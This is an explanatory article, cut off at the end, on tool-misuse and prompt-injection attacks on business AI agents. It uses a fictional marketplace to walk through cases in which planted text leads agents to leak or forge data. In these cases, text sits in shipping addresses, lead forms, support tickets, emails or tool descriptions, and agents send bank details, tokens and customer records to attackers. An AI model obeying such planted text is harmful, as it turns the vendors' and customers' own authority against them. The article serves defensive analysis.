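# Tool misuse attacks on AI agents that list orders and create invoices

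## What is a vendor-facing agent, and what does misusing its tools mean?

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions. Each function the agent may call, such as one that lists orders or creates an invoice, is a *tool*. A *vendor-facing agent* is an agent that a company offers to its *vendors*, the businesses that sell through the company or supply it. *Tool misuse* means getting an agent to use its permitted tools in a way that serves an attacker.

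Several large platforms already offer agents of this kind. The shop platform Shopify says merchants can ask its built-in assistant, Sidekick, to manage orders, edit products and analyse data. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* reported in December 2025 that Amazon's Seller Assistant can take certain actions on a merchant's behalf. *Treasury for agents*, from the payment company Stripe, describes an agent that sets up recipients and transfers funds, with the user approving sensitive transfers. PayPal's assistant lets merchants create invoices in plain language and send them to customers in bulk, using data it looks up in the merchant's own records.

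### A fictional agent with four tools

Quayside is a fictional marketplace for household goods. Its agent, equally fictional, serves vendors who have logged in, and it has four tools:

- `list_orders` returns the vendor's recent orders, each with the buyer's name, the shipping address, the items and the amount.
- `read_balance` returns the vendor's balance and the bank account into which Quayside pays it.
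- `create_invoice` takes a recipient's email address and a list of items, and drafts an invoice.
- `send_invoice` takes an invoice number and emails that invoice to its recipient.

PayPal's *Agent tools reference* has close counterparts to all of these except the balance tool. It lists one tool for transactions, one for creating an invoice and another for sending it. In PayPal's version, as in Quayside's, the model fills in the recipient's address as an argument. It also fills in the name of each item, which is free text.

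### One request, from typing to answer

Suppose a lamp maker who sells on Quayside types "list my recent orders".

Quayside's application first assembles the *context*, the text that the model will process. This contains Quayside's standing instructions to the agent, the lamp maker's request, and a *tool description* for each tool, covering what the tool does and how to call it. A description usually consists of a name, a sentence or two of plain language and a schema (a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts). The model receives these descriptions as text, though developers may think of them as configuration. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the software inserts them into the system message, where the operator's instructions also go.

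The model then produces a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as `{"name": "list_orders", "arguments": {"limit": 10}}`. No orders have been listed yet, because the model has only produced text and has no connection of its own to the order database.

Quayside's application, which is ordinary software, then reads the call, runs the matching function with the credentials that Quayside gave the agent, and fetches the orders. Any firm limit on whose orders come back, or how many, has to be in this code, because only this code accesses the records.

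The result goes back into the same context, again as text. One line of it could look like this:

`20418 | 2 brass lamps | $64.00 | paid | R. Okafor, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds`

The developer chooses the format. In OpenAI's words, "The model will interpret that string as needed." The application then calls the model again, with everything so far in the context, and the model either writes an answer for the lamp maker or emits another tool call. This loop can repeat as often as the task requires. Agents are useful because of this, since a vendor can get an invoice covering last week's orders with a single request. But it also means that whatever the model has just read in the order records can affect which tool it calls next, and both `list_orders` and `send_invoice` are available at that point.

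Many agents now get their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A server offers a set of tools. A client inside the agent's application requests the list, passes it to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

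The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way for people to interact with the agent. Beretta, Carlock and Pease's *MCP Tools*, a study from the software company Elastic, reports that the approval step appears only if the client's design includes it, and that users now tend to accept tool calls wholesale. PayPal's sample configuration for merchants who run its server on their own machines turns on every tool.

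### Who writes what the agent reads

The context holds words from several parties by the time the lamp maker sees an answer. Suppose Quayside built its order and balance tools itself and rents the two invoicing tools from an outside company, the tool provider. The table shows who can add words to each piece of text.

| Text the agent reads | Buyer | Vendor | Platform | Tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
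| Standing instructions | | | yes | |
| Descriptions of the order and balance tools | | | yes | |
| Descriptions of the invoicing tools | | | | yes |
| Request typed to the agent | | yes | | |
| Order number, date, amount | | | yes | |
| Buyer's name and shipping address | yes | | | |
| Product titles | | yes | | |
| Bank account for payouts | | yes | | |
| Results and error messages from the invoicing tools | | | | yes |

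The buyer's row is the worrying one for Quayside, because anyone who buys a lamp can write in it, and the shipping address has to accept fairly free text, since real addresses are irregular. *AI agents and identity risks* (Lazarovitz, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company CyberArk in which text planted in a shipping address made an order-listing agent send out a vendor's bank details. Such text is harmless without an agent. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* notes that it could sit in a database row forever, and that it becomes "a candidate instruction" only when an agent reads it.

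The tool provider's position is easier to overlook. Beretta and colleagues explain that the application typically loads the descriptions of all connected tools into the context when a session starts, so that the model can choose among them. The provider's text is therefore in the model's context even if the vendor never asks for an invoice.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

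Developers try to separate instructions from data by labelling each part of a model's context as operator instructions, user messages or tool output. They train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's, and to use tool output as information without following any instructions in it. If models followed these labels reliably, an order record could contain any text, and the agent would treat a command in the address field as part of the address.

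Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and sends the user's input separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Labels and training can teach a model to treat instructions and data differently, but the underlying mechanism does not separate them. David C therefore thinks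 it quite possible that prompt injection will never be prevented as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Experimental evidence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also suggests that models internally represent text that sounds like a user's request as one, wherever it came from. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the label affects that state. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still put the probability of "user" at 76–88% on average, and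 that of "tool" never above 20%.

This also matters for behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, varying only the words around the planted command. The success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal state marked the command as least user-like to 70% when it marked the command as most user-like. The four models in the classifier work had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ. In another of their tests, all but one of the models obeyed a plain planted command at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance to training on familiar attack patterns, which would leave a model vulnerable to unfamiliar wording.

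OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful, though it has also written, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and whom strangers constantly try to fool. Employers cap the refunds such workers can give rather than wait for workers whom nobody can fool. OpenAI reports that smarter models have become harder to fool with crude commands, and it expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist deception better than a person does, although using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. OpenAI and David C agree that some attempts will get through, so the design has to restrict what the agent can do when that happens.

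### Prompt injection, confused deputies and tool misuse

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* if the attacker types it to the agent and *indirect* if the attacker places it in something the agent reads, such as an order record or a web page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which covers only the indirect kind, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also uses it for attacks by an assistant's own users.

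A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do what they aren't authorized to do themselves. The idea is older than language models, but it applies well to Quayside's agent, which may read the lamp maker's balance and send invoices in the lamp maker's name. A buyer may do neither, so if a buyer's text leads the agent to do both, the buyer has used the lamp maker's authority without stealing a password. Programmers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that anyone who can influence the model has direct access to its tools.

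Tool misuse concerns what the agent then does, and it can occur without prompt injection, just as prompt injection can occur without it. Beretta and colleagues show a planted instruction that only makes an agent present database results in rhyme. This is an injection, but no tool has done anything for an attacker. Unit 42 found that an attacker does not always need an injection, because loosely written instructions may let a user ask for something the agent ought to refuse. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software security risks, lists tool misuse as a risk in its own right.

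Unit 42's definition also includes attacks that exploit bugs inside a tool. In the narrower sense used here, the tools can be free of bugs. Quayside's `send_invoice` would receive a valid invoice number from the right program with valid credentials, and would email the invoice as described. Each tool call in a log might look normal on its own.

### The vendor as victim and the vendor as attacker

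The lamp maker can be either the attacker or the victim. When the lamp maker is the victim, they ask an innocent question, and text that an outsider left in a record steers the agent. OpenAI breaks such attacks into a *source*, a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At Quayside, the shipping address can be the source and `send_invoice` the sink. Checking the lamp maker's identity does not help, because the session is genuine and the lamp maker is allowed to see the bank details; the harm comes from where the agent sends them.

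A vendor who attacks the agent types to it directly and wants something that belongs to the platform or to other vendors. Unit 42 tested attacks by users on an investment assistant it had built for the purpose. Some extracted the agents' private instructions and tool specifications, and one reached another user's data by changing the reference that identified a record. For that last attack, Unit 42 lists scanning the tool for vulnerabilities as the remedy and doesn't mention filtering what the user types. Similarly, for tools that pass identifiers back and forth, the MCP specification treats an identifier as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. If `list_orders` returns only the logged-in vendor's orders, a vendor can't get the agent to show a competitor's orders, whatever they type.

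A vendor can also be a buyer. For example, a vendor who buys a lamp from a competitor can write in the shipping-address field of that order.

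## How did a shipping address make an agent send out bank details?

CyberArk's podcast episode *Why agentic AI is changing the security risk equation* (November 2025) gives the fullest public description of the address attack. Lavi Lazarovitz, who heads research at CyberArk Labs, describes a financial service's agent that vendors can use to list recent orders or create invoices. An attacker places a small order and writes instructions for the model in the shipping-address field. When a vendor later asks for recent orders, the agent also puts the vendor's balance and bank account details into an invoice and sends it to the attacker. Lazarovitz mentions no stolen password or malware.

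### The attack, step by step

Lazarovitz gives the sequence of events but says little about how the financial service built its software. Quayside has tools for the same jobs, so the steps and the missing checks are easier to see there.

The attacker starts by buying something cheap from the lamp maker and typing the instructions in the address field. It is reasonable for Quayside's checkout to accept the order, since the customer has paid and some genuine addresses look odd, but it doesn't check what the field contains. Software could limit the field's length, compare the entry with a postal register or look for wording that resembles a command, and hold anything suspicious for a person to read. That would stop the attack if the software recognised the instructions.

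The database then stores the address exactly as the buyer typed it, as it should. Parameterised queries, the defence against SQL injection, don't help because the attacker isn't trying to give the database a command. Quayside could mark the field as written by an outsider. The mark wouldn't stop the attack by itself, but later software would need the mark in order to treat the buyer's words differently from Quayside's own. The text stays in the database until the lamp maker asks about recent orders. The attacker can't choose when that happens, and if enough other orders arrive first, the planted one may have dropped off the list.

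When the lamp maker asks, Quayside correctly confirms who is asking, and `list_orders` correctly returns only the lamp maker's orders. But the tool could have returned fewer fields. If the lamp maker only wants to know what sold, the items and amounts are enough, and an address that never enters the model's context can't influence the model. Leaving out the address would only have worked for requests that didn't need it. On the podcast, Lazarovitz has the vendor ask for "recent orders and shipping addresses", so the tool would have had to return the field that held the instructions. The written version that Lazarovitz published the following week mentions only a request to list orders.

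The agent goes wrong when the model reads the address and follows the instructions in it, although no component has broken down. Better training would make this rarer, but Quayside couldn't rely on it to prevent every case.

Next the model outputs a call to the invoice tool. The application runs it because it is well formed and has valid credentials, without checking whether it matches the lamp maker's request. If the application had allowed only `list_orders` while answering that request, it would not have created the invoice.

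The model needs the balance and the bank details to fill the invoice. The lamp maker is entitled to see both, so `read_balance` correctly returns them to the lamp maker's agent. Lazarovitz says that the planted text asked the model to fetch this information and add it to an invoice, but doesn't say which tool supplied it. At Quayside, `read_balance` is separate from the invoice tool, and hiding most of the account number in its results would have kept the full number from the model. In the real system, the invoice tool may have supplied the bank details, since sellers often print them on invoices so that customers can pay. A check for account numbers in outgoing invoices would then flag ordinary ones. The balance is easier to catch, because a seller has no reason to tell a customer how much money is in the account.

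Finally, `send_invoice` delivers the invoice to the recipient named in it, which is its job. An obvious safeguard would be to send invoices only to the vendor's customers, but the attacker has placed an order and so is a customer. It would work better to show the finished invoice to the lamp maker, who never asked for one, before it goes out. Lazarovitz doesn't say whether the real agent had an approval step of this kind. (Designers can also change what an invoice tool is able to put in an invoice, which would remove the problem earlier.)

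### The two conditions Lazarovitz names

Lazarovitz says the attack succeeded because the system didn't filter the text in the address field and the agent had access to an invoice tool that it didn't need for listing orders. On the podcast, Lazarovitz adds that "we saw that we could mitigate the threat" by changing either condition. CyberArk gives no details of a test with a filter in place or with the invoice tool removed.

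The steps at Quayside suggest that the attack also required the model to follow the planted text and the invoice to go out without the vendor stopping it. Still, the point about the invoice tool is sound even without a test, because if the application blocks that tool, the model can't send an invoice, whatever it has read.

The point about filtering is weaker because the filter has to recognise the text, and a very similar case suggests that this can be hard. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* describes a controlled demonstration by the company, which sells monitoring for agents. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a request to log in again. The request appeared inside the bank's own app, but it was phishing,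 an attempt to trick the customer into giving something away.

The bank already had filters, but Blue41 explains that they missed the text because it avoided the usual giveaway phrases and blended in with ordinary transaction data. The text became dangerous only once the assistant retrieved it and put it into the model's context, a step that a filter examining one field at a time can't detect.

Filtering might work better on addresses than on payment descriptions, because software can check an address against a postal register. But CyberArk hasn't released the text its researchers planted, so outsiders can't judge whether an ordinary filter would have caught it.

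Blue41's case also shows that restricting tools does not prevent every attack. The bank's assistant did its damage through what it wrote to the customer, without needing a tool to send anything out. Removing the financial service's invoice tool would have kept the bank details from leaving in an invoice, but the planted text could still have made the agent show the vendor a false message. Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies, including passing the model fewer fields written by outsiders and restricting the links it may show. Blue41 reports that the measures they put in place fixed the vulnerability.

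### How the versions differ

CyberArk published four descriptions of the attack, or of a very similar one, between 13 November and 4 December 2025. *Agentic AI security* (Harvey, 2025) summarised an online event at which Lazarovitz spoke about the lab's work. David Puner, the podcast's host, opened the episode with a short scenario and then interviewed Lazarovitz. An article by Lazarovitz followed.

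| Version | Who asks for the orders | Where the planted text is | What the agent is for | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, 13 November | not stated | a database record; also mentions a poisoned MCP connection | financial services | exposes sensitive data and issues unauthorised invoices |
| Puner's introduction, 26 November | a support representative | shipping address | routine finance tasks, including orders and invoices | pulls bank details, vendor balances and other financial data |
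| Lazarovitz on the podcast, 26 November | a vendor | shipping address | listing orders or creating invoices | sends the balance and bank details to the attacker in an invoice |
| Lazarovitz's article, 4 December | a vendor | shipping address | mainly listing orders | sends bank details to the attacker in an invoice |

The largest discrepancy concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Harvey writes that the researchers succeeded by poisoning an MCP connection. Lazarovitz doesn't mention this when describing the attack, either on the podcast or in the article. Later in the podcast episode, Lazarovitz recommends MCP as a way to keep credentials away from agents and to let security teams see what agents are doing.

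Harvey's wording could mean that the attacker controlled a tool server or rewrote a tool description. That would be a different attack, since it requires a hostile or compromised tool provider, while the address attack requires only a purchase. But Harvey also places the planted text in a database record, which fits Lazarovitz's version better. A broad definition of tool poisoning would reconcile the two accounts. Thompson (2026), in *Inside CyberArk Labs*, defines it as manipulating "tool descriptions, schemas, or outputs". By that definition, an order tool connected through MCP is poisoned once it returns an address containing instructions. Harvey probably meant this, though CyberArk hasn't confirmed that the agent used MCP.

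A vendor's session should reach only that vendor's records, but Puner's support representative works for the platform and may be able to open the records of many vendors, so the same planted text could expose far more. Lazarovitz's version is the better guide to what the lab did. Lazarovitz speaks of a vendor both times, while Puner seems to have been telling an illustrative story about a finance team trying out a new agent on a Friday afternoon.

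Lazarovitz's two accounts also differ. On the podcast, creating invoices is one of the agent's two jobs. In the article, the agent's "primary function" is only to list orders, which makes the invoice tool look like an oversight. If vendors were supposed to create invoices with the agent, it needed the tool, and the issue is whether it should have had access to that tool while handling a request to list orders.

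### What CyberArk has not published

Lazarovitz called the target "a known financial service" and withheld its name because the disclosure process was still under way. In that process, researchers report a weakness privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. A year later, CyberArk appears to have published no technical report on the attack. It hasn't named the company or said whether the weakness was fixed.

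Thompson's article would have been a natural place for an update, but the address attack is not among the six of the lab's 2025 research projects it reviews. For the lab's work on agents, Thompson refers readers to Reiner (2025), in *Agents Under Attack*, published in April 2025, seven months before the podcast. A version of Harvey's event summary on another site, Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic AI Security* (2025), leaves out the demonstration and the remark about MCP, and has general warnings about prompt injection and compromised tool connections. The omission doesn't amount to a retraction, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain it.

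CyberArk also hasn't said which model the agent used, and models differ in how often they follow planted commands. It's unclear whether the researchers attacked the company's working agent from their lab or attacked a copy they had built. Lazarovitz's article describes an attack on an agent "deployed by a financial services company", while on the podcast Lazarovitz speaks of "the attack we implemented in our Lab targeting the financial service". A copy might lack approval steps or limits that the company's own system has.

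Lazarovitz doesn't say how many times the researchers tried the attack or how often the agent sent the invoice. Other security companies have given such figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet Security's attack on a coding agent also relied on planted records and worked nine times out of ten. One success shows that an attack is possible, but a platform needs the success rate to estimate its losses.

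Even a low success rate could make the attack worthwhile if orders are cheap. Suppose each planted order has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. If an attacker places 100 orders with different vendors, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, though each vendor's risk from a single order is still 2%. CyberArk's account doesn't show whether the real success rate is closer to 2% or to 90%.

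### CyberArk's commercial interest

CyberArk sells access controls for AI agents. The event that Harvey summarised included a preview of its Secure AI Agents product, and the podcast episode promoted the product about a month before its release. Lazarovitz describes it as a gateway between agents and the systems they use, intended to reduce agents' privileges and how long they hold them. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of CyberArk in February 2026, so CyberArk Labs and Unit 42 now have the same owner. In May, Palo Alto Networks launched an upgraded product, Idira, which existing CyberArk customers can extend to agents by buying extra licences.

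This interest is a reason to be more cautious about the lesson Lazarovitz draws than about the steps of the attack. Lazarovitz says that an agent's identity, meaning the credentials and permissions it works under, "appears in every attack vector" the lab has studied. Blue41 found a nearly identical weakness and uses its account to argue for monitoring how agents behave, which is what it sells. Both remedies may be worth having, but neither company has published a comparison showing that its own works better than the alternatives.

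Other companies' work supports CyberArk's central finding that text planted in a business record can redirect an agent during a routine request. Blue41 produced the same effect at a bank. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how attackers could exploit Salesforce's Einstein assistant by planting customer records. Trend Micro uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which planted text makes an agent use its authorised tools against the party it serves. These companies all profit from concern about agents, but they worked on different systems, and academic experiments on how models confuse tool output with user requests also support this finding.

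CyberArk is the only source for the claims that a well-known financial service had an agent with this weakness and that a filter on the address field would have been enough to protect it. A platform can test its own agent by placing an order on a copy of its system, with harmless instructions in the address field, and checking which tools the agent calls.

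## What other text can steer an agent's business tools?

Outsiders' words can reach an agent through web forms, support tickets and email, as well as shipping addresses. Each tool also comes with a description that someone outside the company may have written. Researchers have used all of these to make an agent misuse its permitted tools against the company that runs it.

### Records that strangers can write

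Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with the customer records companies keep in its software. A company can put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on its public website. Whatever a visitor types goes into the customer database as a *lead*, a record of a possible customer. *ForcedLeak* (2025), a report by Noma Labs, the research group of the security company Noma, shows how one such lead could make an agent give away the email addresses of the other leads.

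The researchers first asked an Agentforce agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered, which suggested that it would handle requests unrelated to its job. They then looked for a form field long enough for instructions. The name, company and email fields hold between 40 and 80 characters each, but the description field holds 42,000, so they wrote their instructions there, phrased as questions from the prospective customer.

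Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to check that lead, answer its questions and draft a reply, which a sales team might do every day. This request also made the attack easier than CyberArk's, because the employee had more or less invited the agent to follow the instructions in the record. In CyberArk's attack, the vendor only wanted a list of orders.

The agent searched the customer database, which it was allowed to do, and collected the leads' email addresses. The planted text then had the agent end its answer with a picture whose web address contained those email addresses. When the software displaying the answer tried to load the picture, it sent that web address to the server that was supposed to hold the picture, so the data left without any messaging tool.

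Salesforce defended against this with a list of the sites from which its pages may load pictures. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma Labs bought it for $5. Noma Labs reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back the domain. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), it also began to block its agents from producing links to sites outside a list of trusted addresses. Salesforce describes this as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection", so a planted lead could still influence the agent.

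About seven months after Noma Labs published its report, Capsule Security showed that public forms could make agents on both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio leak company data, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. In the Agentforce case, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the attacker's text again came in through a public lead form, but the agent sent the data out by email, which a list of trusted web addresses doesn't restrict. In the Microsoft case, a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, triggered actions connected to the agent and sent customer data to an outside address.

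Both companies have patched these flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the public record of the Microsoft flaw, classifies it as command injection, a category for software that fails to neutralise special characters before running a command. That label may be too optimistic because, if David C is right about language models, removing any set of characters would not make the text safe.

Planted records can also make an assistant change data. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* gives more detail on the attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant that Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference. Some companies let Einstein process new support cases automatically. Zenity planted cases that made it replace the customer email address on every case, so that later correspondence would pass through the attacker's server. Staff might not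 notice for some time, because they would still appear to be writing to their customers. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025.

### A support ticket that was both the way in and the way out

Supabase provides databases for software developers and an MCP server that lets an agent query them. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) summarises an attack on this setup that a team at General Analysis described in July 2025. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. In one ticket, an attacker has written instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens (credentials for connecting other services) and add its contents to the same ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

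Support staff need to write where customers can read, and the agent could write there too. The attacker therefore needed no email tool or picture link.

Supabase lets developers set rules about which rows each user may see, but General Analysis pointed out that the agent's database account was exempt from them, so the agent could reach the token table. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass these rules, though it accepts that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The rules would have stopped the attacker from reading the table directly but did not restrict the agent, so this was a clear case of a confused deputy.

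Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket. Supabase is less confident about that mode and still calls prompt injection the main concern when it is on. ForcedLeak supports Supabase's caution, because an agent that can only read a database may still leak what it has read through a link in its answer.

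Supabase also tried adding warnings around query results that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to *production data*, the live records of a working business. That advice is practical for developers who are building an application, but not for a vendor-facing agent, which vendors use to see their real orders. Supabase said in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

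### Email that starts the agent

Text planted in stored records usually has no effect until someone asks the agent a question, but an attacker can start an agent that answers email by sending it a message. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes Zenity's attack on such an agent. Zenity built a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had presented as an example on YouTube. Any email to the copy's inbox started it, and it then looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right employee.

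Zenity's first emails got the agent to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. A later email asked it to send the contents of one source, a file showing which employee looked after which account, to the attacker's address. The agent sent the whole file. The file held only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that an agent like this could leak about 100 rows at once. Zenity then had the agent use its tool for fetching Salesforce records, and the agent emailed out as many full customer records as would fit in a message.

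The agent needed both tools because forwarding a customer's request meant looking up the customer and sending an email. The weak point was that the model filled in the recipient, as it does at Quayside when it drafts an invoice.

Email also gives the attacker quick feedback. A buyer who plants text in a Quayside order can't tell that the attack worked unless an invoice arrives. Zenity got replies within seconds and could use each one to write the next email.

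Zenity attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, so the demonstration is better evidence about Copilot Studio than about McKinsey. The copy used Salesforce in place of McKinsey's own databases and may have lacked protections that McKinsey's agent had. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that anyone on the internet could reach, but it doesn't say how many could both read customer records and send email to any address.

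Zenity reported the weakness on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. The original emails stopped working after the fix. Microsoft didn't explain what it changed, but Sharbat's tests suggest that it mainly added a classifier to filter out injected instructions. Sharbat expects other wordings to get past the classifier. Zenity has a commercial interest in that view, but Capsule Security's successful attack on Copilot Studio a year later suggests that Sharbat was right.

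Sharbat also advises companies to list the email addresses that can start an agent. Ordinary software can enforce the list whatever the email contains. This would suit an agent that serves a fixed group of suppliers, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from unknown senders.

### A tool whose description changes after approval

Connected tools can expose an agent to attack even if the company keeps strangers' text away from it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description. The frameworks developers use to build agents don't check the description before the model reads it. They also don't check the description of each argument, which the model uses when it fills in a call.

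In June 2026 Microsoft described how someone could use this against an agent that handles vendor invoices. Microsoft presents the case as an attack pattern, names no affected organisation, and doesn't say that anyone carried out this attack. It does say that attackers used the underlying techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026.

In Microsoft's scenario, a finance team builds a Copilot Studio agent with three tools. One reads the company's list of approved vendors, and another handles email with them. An outside company supplies the third, an "enrichment" tool that checks a vendor's bank details against a reference database. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside tool without a separate security review.

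The attack then has four phases:

1. **The description changes.** A developer pushes an update to the enrichment tool's server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description that the model reads now contains extra instructions among its formatting advice. They direct the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and include the summary whenever it calls the tool, supposedly to help detect fraud.
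2. **The agent accepts the new version.** MCP passes on changes to descriptions automatically. Unless the company has set up its system to require fresh approval, the new text takes effect under the old one.
3. **An analyst asks a routine question about one supplier.** The agent gathers the thirty invoices as well and sends the summary to the enrichment tool as part of the bank check.
4. **The data leaves.** The enrichment server returns a believable answer that the details are valid, and passes the invoice summary to the attacker. The analyst sees only the answer.

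This attack would be hard to spot from any single step. The company had approved the tool, the analyst had permission to see the invoices, and the outgoing call went to a server on the company's list of permitted destinations. The combination looks wrong because a question about one supplier shouldn't require thirty invoices.

Quayside is in a similar position with its two rented invoicing tools. If the provider changed the description of `create_invoice`, the new text would reach every vendor's session.

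A patch can't fix this pattern because it doesn't depend on a software bug. Microsoft recommends that companies review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions, allow only the tools an agent needs, and inspect the data in outgoing calls. Microsoft sells products for much of this, but a company can check descriptions without them by keeping a copy of the text it approved and comparing it with what the server sends.

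### False data without any command

An attacker can sometimes gain more by putting a false fact into an agent's answer than by stealing data. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity got Google's Gemini to give the attacker's bank account when a user asked for a customer's. Google later said it had deployed defences against this type of issue. Zenity's attack relied on planted instructions, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can get similar results without giving the agent any command.

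They divide the data an agent reads into two parts. *Trusted data* comes from the tool or service itself, such as an order number or the name of an email's sender. *Untrusted data* is whatever outsiders can write, such as the body of the email. Let *I* stand for the agent's instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. If *M* is the model's output, an injected command works when

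*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

The model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In *agent data injection*, the attacker's text passes for trusted data instead:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The instructions are untouched, so the agent carries on with the user's task and relies on facts that the attacker made up.

An attacker can imitate the punctuation that separates one field or record from the next. Suppose the lamp maker asks which orders buyers have paid for. A buyer who hasn't paid has filled the address field with text that resembles the end of one order followed by a second order, marked as paid. Quayside's database still holds one unpaid order with a strange address, but the model may interpret it as two orders, and the agent may tell the lamp maker to ship the second.

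Programmers have long dealt with a similar trick by *escaping*, or marking punctuation inside a field so that a program reads it as plain text. This works because a conventional program follows exact rules. Choi and colleagues found that models often treat escaped punctuation as real structure anyway. Even when the researchers used dollar signs in place of quotation marks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 38.8% of cases.

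That figure comes from the first of two experiments. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 157 test cases, each asking a simple question about a tool's output, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted how often the models returned the attacker's data. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time on JSON, a common format for business records, and 33.3–100% of the time on web pages. Complete fake records worked much better than loose fake fields, which succeeded on JSON in at most 20% of cases.

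In the second experiment, Choi and colleagues tested whole agents using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They added 108 data injection attacks to its 96 user tasks. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defences, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the 935 command injections that AgentDojo already contained.

This large gap probably overstates how much more dangerous forged data will remain than planted commands. AgentDojo's commands were already public, and developers have trained models to resist attacks like them, whereas the forged data was new. Training on forged records might narrow the gap. Only nine of the 108 attacks involved banking, and the whole-agent tests used a single model from December 2025. Still, the result shows that resistance to planted commands doesn't carry over to planted facts.

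Defences built to stop injected commands stopped few of the 108 attacks. A filter that looks for injected instructions caught none. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, let 94 through because the actions usually matched. Strict information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what it may influence, stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

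A defence with less overhead added a random code to the name of each field so that an attacker couldn't produce a convincing copy. This lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks. The attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was adding up. Order agents are at risk from these attacks because "list my recent orders" is this type of request.

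Choi and colleagues also attacked products that people use:

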